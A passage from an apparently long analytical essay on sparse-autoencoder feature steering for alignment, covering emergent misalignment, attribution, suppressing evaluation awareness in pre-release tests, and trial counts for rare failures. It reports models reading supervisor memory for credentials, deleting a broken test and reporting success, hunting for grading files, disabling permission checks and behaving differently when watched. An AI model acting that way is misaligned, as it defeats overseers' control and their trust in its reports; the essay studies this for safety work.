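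The effects don't add up here either. In the 9B model, switching off the alignment adjustments alone raises the loss by 0.21 and switching off the style adjustments alone raises it by 0.75, a sum of 0.96, but switching off both raised it by 1.64. With the style adjustments already off, removing the alignment adjustments raises the loss by 0.89, over four times as much as removing them alone. The alignment features therefore mattered more than testing each group separately suggests. Style still has the larger effect whether the two groups are compared when removed first or when removed second, so the conclusion holds for the adapter, but in a weaker form.

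Retraining the adapter without access to style features gave this idea some practical support. TruthfulQA scores rose by four points in the smaller model and by less than one in the larger. AlpacaEval win rates recovered slightly, to 2.9% and 5.6% respectively.

### What a reader of the labels learns

According to the web page for *CorrSteer* (2025), every steering decision can be traced to specific, human-readable features. A person can at least read all of a fixed list of 25 features, but FSRL adjusts an average of 58 features per token in the 9B model, or about 17,000 adjustments in a 300-token reply. The ten features it amplifies most have labels such as French computer instructions, medical statistics and software licences. A person could not infer from these labels that the model would lose its ability to do arithmetic.

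Ferrao and colleagues answer that groups of features are informative even if individual features are not. This is reasonable, and ordinary fine-tuning would not have revealed their style result so directly. But that result depends on how the features were sorted into groups, and the sorting agreed only moderately with human judgement (0.45 to 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The result may also describe only the adapter. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same objective left the 9B model's mathematical ability intact, so it must have changed the model in a different way.

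DSPA learned from the same preference data, so the two methods can be compared. Of the 50 features DSPA most tends to suppress, 34 concern managing a conversation, such as polite openings and filler phrases, compared with 15 in a random sample. Only one concerns structure, such as lists and layout, compared with six in the random sample. Both methods make little use of features for ethics or safety, but the two audits suggest different things about what the preference data reward. DSPA's points to conversational manner, while the other points to formatting. The methods use different layers and categories, which may explain the disagreement.

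Wedgwood and colleagues claim less than the *CorrSteer* page does. They say that DSPA can log exactly which features it changed at which token, but that the log isn't a complete causal explanation of the reply and that no person has systematically checked the labels, which a language model wrote. For example, the one safety-related feature among the 50 is labeled as being about questions or statements involving illegal or clearly harmful activities, and it ranks second among the features that DSPA suppresses. Given that label, suppressing the feature might make the model less likely to write harmful text, or it might make the model less likely to notice that a request is harmful.

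## Feature steering in production models

Feature steering has three possible uses in a production model, and they require different degrees of trust. A developer can use it to investigate why a model behaves as it does. A misleading feature would then waste only some research time, because the developer can check a suspected cause in other ways. A developer can also steer a model during testing before release, for instance to make it less likely to treat its input as a test. A misleading result might then help an unsafe model pass, though other tests could still catch the problem. Correcting a model while it serves the public requires the most trust, because every side effect reaches users and nobody checks most of the replies.

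### Finding the cause of a behaviour

OpenAI has used SAE features to investigate *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and co-authors had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws made it give malicious replies to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced this effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples per subject. A model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten quick ways to make money.

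To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o as it read ordinary pretraining text. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features by adding its direction at every token. For the most effective ones, they tuned the strength so that no more than 10% of replies were incoherent, which left ten features.

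Amplifying any of the ten features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models made those models less misaligned. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and also on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a part. A model steered with it writes like a comic-book villain. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues infer that GPT-4o learned many such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

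This is among the best evidence that SAE features can explain something about a production model. The steering worked in both directions and in several separately fine-tuned models, and the SAE was not trained on the fine-tuning data. But the team picked the ten features for their effect on the same 44 prompts, so the measured effects are probably somewhat too large. No single feature accounts for the whole behaviour. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, whereas amplifying a satire feature did reduce it. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any one feature.

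It is still unclear whether features found by examining a misaligned model caused the change or only describe its result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing interventions on them with interventions on random directions. OpenAI had already made the original GPT-4o misbehave, which suggested that the cause existed before fine-tuning.

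The toxic persona feature was also useful without steering. In the cases tested, the increase in its activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. The feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored zero for misalignment. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring features during training as an early warning of misalignment.

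However, the team used ordinary fine-tuning to repair the model. About 120 examples of secure code cut the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. The feature helped the team understand the problem, and after that they did not need to keep steering the model. They also describe their case as fairly easy, because they knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it at will, and were comparing two versions of a model separated by a short, narrow round of training.

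### Attribution

Comparing feature activations before and after fine-tuning requires a well-behaved version of the model, and the features that become more active may not be the ones that cause the misbehaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) avoids both limitations by estimating each feature's contribution to a particular reply.

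Let $x_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{x}$ the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ the gradient of the model's loss on the reply with respect to $x_t$. (The loss is low when the model considers the reply likely.) The *attribution* of feature $i$ at that token is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Attribution estimates how much resetting the activation's component along $d_i$ to its average would raise the loss. If each unit along $d_i$ lowers the loss by 0.2 and the activation lies 3 units above average in that direction, the attribution is 0.6. A second feature with the same gradient but an average component gets an attribution of zero, because it could have promoted the reply but didn't. Attribution identifies directions that did produce an output, whereas the gradient methods that Drechsel and Herbold found best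 for steering identify directions that could produce it.

The method needs only one gradient calculation per reply to cover all two million features, whereas steering with each feature in turn would take millions of runs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing focused on the misbehaviour by sampling a good and a bad reply to the same prompt, subtracting one attribution from the other, and averaging over many such pairs. The formula does not use the encoder, so it might find a feature that absorption has kept from activating. The estimate is linear, so it fails where the gradient changes a lot between $x_t$ and $\bar{x}$.

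Researchers tested whether attribution could identify useful sparse autoencoder features for steering two misbehaving models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They collected 35 pairs of replies from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they steered with the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the paired replies and, for comparison, with the 100 whose activation differed most between that model and a well-behaved one. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

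The same feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", ranked first in the attribution list in both cases. Amplifying it in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest effect of any feature tested. Its direction promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and it activates most strongly on emotional political argument.

The connection between the two behaviours is a valuable lead for further research because it was unexpected. But the feature looks much less suitable for permanent suppression, because the study did not measure how suppression affects requests that call for emotional political argument, such as help with a campaign speech.

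### Testing a model before release

Developers test a new model on invented scenarios, and recent models often recognise them as tests. If a model behaved well only because a scenario looked like a test, it would pass and then behave worse in use. Developers can check for this by using steering to suppress the model's *evaluation awareness* (its internal representation of being in a test) and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

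In 2025, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SAE features and reported the experiment in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about its tests of a new model. The features had become more active during training, and inhibiting those related to evaluation awareness increased misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also inhibited random features as a control, to separate the effect of reduced awareness from the effect of disturbing the model at all.

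Anthropic had an SAE for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model whose card appeared in April 2026, but ran this test with contrastive vectors. One vector contrasted prompts in which an AI agent realises it is being tested with prompts in which it doesn't. Another contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and a third contrasted agents that behave differently when watched with agents that don't. The control vectors came from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The team subtracted each vector at every layer, at about a tenth of the average activation length, which was roughly the largest size that didn't make the model produce odd text.

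Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview, not the released one, to suppress its evaluation awareness. This made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The biggest change was in its willingness to help with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

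The results for the next model were harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports steering at a tenth of the earlier strength on 200 scenarios, chosen partly because they often made the model talk about being tested. Only the vector for behaving differently when watched had a clear effect, reducing talk of tests and increasing misaligned behaviour. One of the other vectors had no more effect than the noise. However, some of the control vectors about trains changed misaligned behaviour by a comparable amount, so part of the apparent effect of suppressing evaluation awareness may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

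The vectors may also affect more than their names suggest. Anthropic acknowledges Aranguri and Bloom's finding that a vector contrasting tests with conversations may also make a model chattier and friendlier, and some of the company's own experiments support it. A friendlier model might go along with a harmful request for reasons unrelated to tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi discusses a similar experiment on an earlier model and another possible explanation, that asking "is this a test?" is part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also ask this when facing a real attacker, and suppressing the question would make the model look worse than it is. He says this shouldn't be very hard to test.

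A null result is even less informative, because steering may not have suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. According to thezvi, steering Opus 4.6 reduced how often it mentioned being tested but apparently had much less effect on awareness it didn't express. So if misbehaviour doesn't rise under steering, a developer can't conclude that the model behaves equally well when it believes nobody is testing it. But a rise that clearly exceeds the rise with control vectors is a good reason to investigate further.

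### A feature that works in both directions

The Mythos Preview card also contains one of the clearest cases of a feature behaving differently from what its label suggests. In an internal session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials. When the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to read them from the memory of its supervising program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the attempt and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

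Anthropic reran the session many times while steering with this feature. When the feature was suppressed, the model searched for credentials less often and continued the task by ordinary means. When the feature was amplified, the model also searched less often, but because it tended to stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. A developer who measured only how often the model searched for credentials would have judged the two settings equally good and missed the refusals.

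In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misaligned action more common, and only stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, so weak amplification makes the model consider the act and strong amplification makes it refuse. As evidence, it notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represent unpleasant, agitated states such as disgust and rage. But the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, which is weak, and the explanation remains a guess. A developer who chose too low a strength could increase the behaviour they meant to prevent.

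Another experiment compared SAE features whose labels seemed relevant with emotion and personality vectors, both made by contrasting activations. The team took real sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, cut each one off just before the action, and let the model continue under steering. Only three groups of vectors had reliable effects, all of them emotion or personality vectors. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. Steering towards frustration, or towards a cautious or perfectionist personality, made them rarer. Few people would have predicted the first result from the vectors' names, so other steering vectors can have surprising effects too.

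### Feature effects that change during training

Anthropic also tried to explain how post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had changed the model's conduct. It had the pretrained and final versions continue the same sessions from just before a misaligned action. The final version cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the pretrained one, but was deceptive or destructive somewhat less often.

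The team could not trace these changes to particular features. The effect of steering with a given feature often differed between stages of post-training, so a change in behaviour could come from a change in how active the feature was or in how later layers used it. The team also found no clear relationship between a feature's causal effect and how much its activation had shifted. Searching the training data for phrases and commands typical of the bad behaviour did work in some cases, and turned up examples that had rewarded something very similar.

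OpenAI had more success with GPT-4o, but that fine-tuning was brief and taught one thing, whereas a full round of post-training teaches many. Wang and colleagues warned that longer training might need other tools, such as crosscoders.

The changing effects are the more serious finding for anyone hoping to steer a production model, because developers keep training their models. A feature that reduced deception in March might do something else in May, even with the same direction and label. Retraining the SAE wouldn't solve this, because the change is in the later layers.

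### What has joined SAE features

Anthropic still used SAE features to help audit Mythos Preview. It sampled transcripts from training, flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception or unsafe behaviour were unusually active, and had Claude sort the results before people read the most worrying ones. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for files about how its work would be scored. The model found those files. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems it found this way but never trained the model on the feature activations themselves.

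In the same audit, the team ran into a gap in the SAE's coverage. During one training session, the model deleted a test file after its own change had broken the test, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. On roughly a tenth of the tokens, another tool indicated that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge this. SAE features for rule-breaking were active at the time, but the team found none for awareness of a grader and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned one. Anthropic also failed to measure grader awareness with SAEs in Mythos 5. It attributed this to either missing features or poor labels, and noted that awareness of a grader is a complex concept made up of simpler ones.

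The other tool was an early form of the *natural language autoencoder*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method in full. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The method can describe a combination of concepts in a sentence even when no SAE feature exists for that combination, whereas an SAE has a fixed list of features that someone must label afterwards.

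However, training does not require the descriptions to be faithful, and they sometimes include invented details. Anthropic therefore checks them against contrastive vectors, but when it measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 with both methods, the results were only weakly correlated. In several cases described in the June card, a probe for an emotion such as boredom or anxiety flagged a transcript, and the natural language autoencoder then produced a possible explanation.

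These methods are mainly for reading a model's activations. Developers could perhaps also steer with them by rebuilding activations from two descriptions that differ in one respect and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They would then have to test the resulting vectors for all the same problems.

By November, Anthropic was using an AI investigator with access to interpretability tools to score evaluation awareness. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Steering was supposed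 to provide that estimate, and it is still needed even with better tools for detecting awareness.

### Steering a model that serves the public

The public has used steered models mainly as demonstrations. For about a day in May 2024, Anthropic let people talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified. Goodfire's tools let outside developers adjust features in open Llama models. Both showed what steering does, but neither was a safety measure that users depended on.

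The nearest thing to steering as a safeguard in a public model came with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic wanted to stop other companies from using it to build competing frontier models, arguing that they might develop powerful AI without adequate protections. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which said that the model would become less effective on such requests through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Users would not see this happen. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

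Researchers and developers were furious. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics called the limits secret sabotage and that the company apologised within about a day. The revised card describes a visible safeguard instead. When a request triggers the detector in Anthropic's own apps, it goes to an older Opus model and the user is told.

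The original card did not say that the steering vectors came from SAE features, or how much they contributed compared with the other two methods. Anthropic also had the unusual aim of making answers to these requests worse, so the general loss of ability that O'Brien and colleagues found in Phi-3 Mini would not have been a drawback. A developer who wants a more honest model, however, needs the rest of each answer to stay as good as before. The episode therefore shows that a developer was willing to consider steering in a public model, but it provides hardly any evidence that steering can correct one.

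Hidden steering can make users distrust a model's answers. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card, explains that secrecy is attractive because attackers can learn exactly which requests set off a visible safeguard, so the developer has to make it trigger more widely to compensate. But if users know that the model may be quietly holding back, many more than 0.03% of them will wonder whether a disappointing answer was deliberate. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* therefore argues that developers should guarantee what they do to a model while it runs, as well as publish how they train it to behave.

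Falling back to the older Opus model also has a practical advantage, because the developer has already tested that model as a whole. A steered Fable 5 is in effect a new model and needs its own tests.

No comparable case of a developer correcting a public model with SAE features is publicly known. Developers don't have to disclose how they run their models, so one may be doing this privately. But in the published work discussed here, OpenAI repaired GPT-4o by fine-tuning, and Anthropic addressed some of the problems it found by changing the training, even though both had large SAEs and the expertise to steer with them.

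### How many trials a correction needs

A developer might want to rely on steering to prevent a serious failure, such as an AI agent disabling its own permission checks. Such failures can be very rare. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that internal monitoring caught the model launching other agents with permission checks disabled, or working around safety classifiers, in fewer than 0.01% of replies. A useful test of steering must therefore be able to detect a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

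If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For $p = 1/10{,}000$, this gives 29,956 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 47,000, and with two, to about 63,000. The table shows what smaller tests could establish, using the number of prompts or scenarios in two of the experiments above. Neither team was trying to rule out rare failures.

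| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 44 (prompts in OpenAI's misalignment test) | above 6.6%, or 1 in 15 |
| 200 (scenarios in Anthropic's June steering test) | above 1.5%, or 1 in 67 |
| 3,000 | above 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | above 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A large developer can easily generate 30,000 replies, but making them independent is harder. If the developer samples 150 replies from each of 200 scenarios, replies within a scenario will tend to succeed or fail together. With a modest correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by $1 + 149 \times 0.1 = 15.9$. The 30,000 replies are then equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones, enough to rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 630.

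The scenarios also have to resemble real use, and the model has to treat them as real. If it identifies 40% of them as tests and behaves better as a result, only the other 18,000 trials are evidence of how it behaves in deployment, and the limit rises to 1 in 6,000. Replaying real requests through the steered model, without showing anyone the replies, would help with both problems. It would work less well for agents, because their actions change what happens next.

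If the judge of the replies misses one failure in ten, the number of trials needed rises to about 33,000. Wrongly flagging one reply in a thousand would leave about 30 transcripts for people to read, which is manageable.

Showing that steering reduces a rare failure takes far more replies than showing that the failure is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 470,000 replies with steering and as many without.

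A developer can use a smaller sample by testing on prompts that bring out the failure, as Anthropic did when it restarted sessions just before a destructive action. If the unsteered model fails in 20% of such trials, about 200 trials with steering and 200 without are enough to detect a fall to 10%. This is by far the best way to find out whether steering works at all. But it covers only the kinds of failure that the developer has already seen. Steering may introduce new failures anywhere in ordinary use, so the developer still needs the large sample to look for them. The developer may also need to check long conversations to the end, in case the model recovers from the steering partway through, as Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did.

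These numbers apply to one version of a model with one set of features at one strength, so the developer would have to repeat the trials after each update. Anthropic published system cards for at least three new models between 9 June and 22 September 2026.
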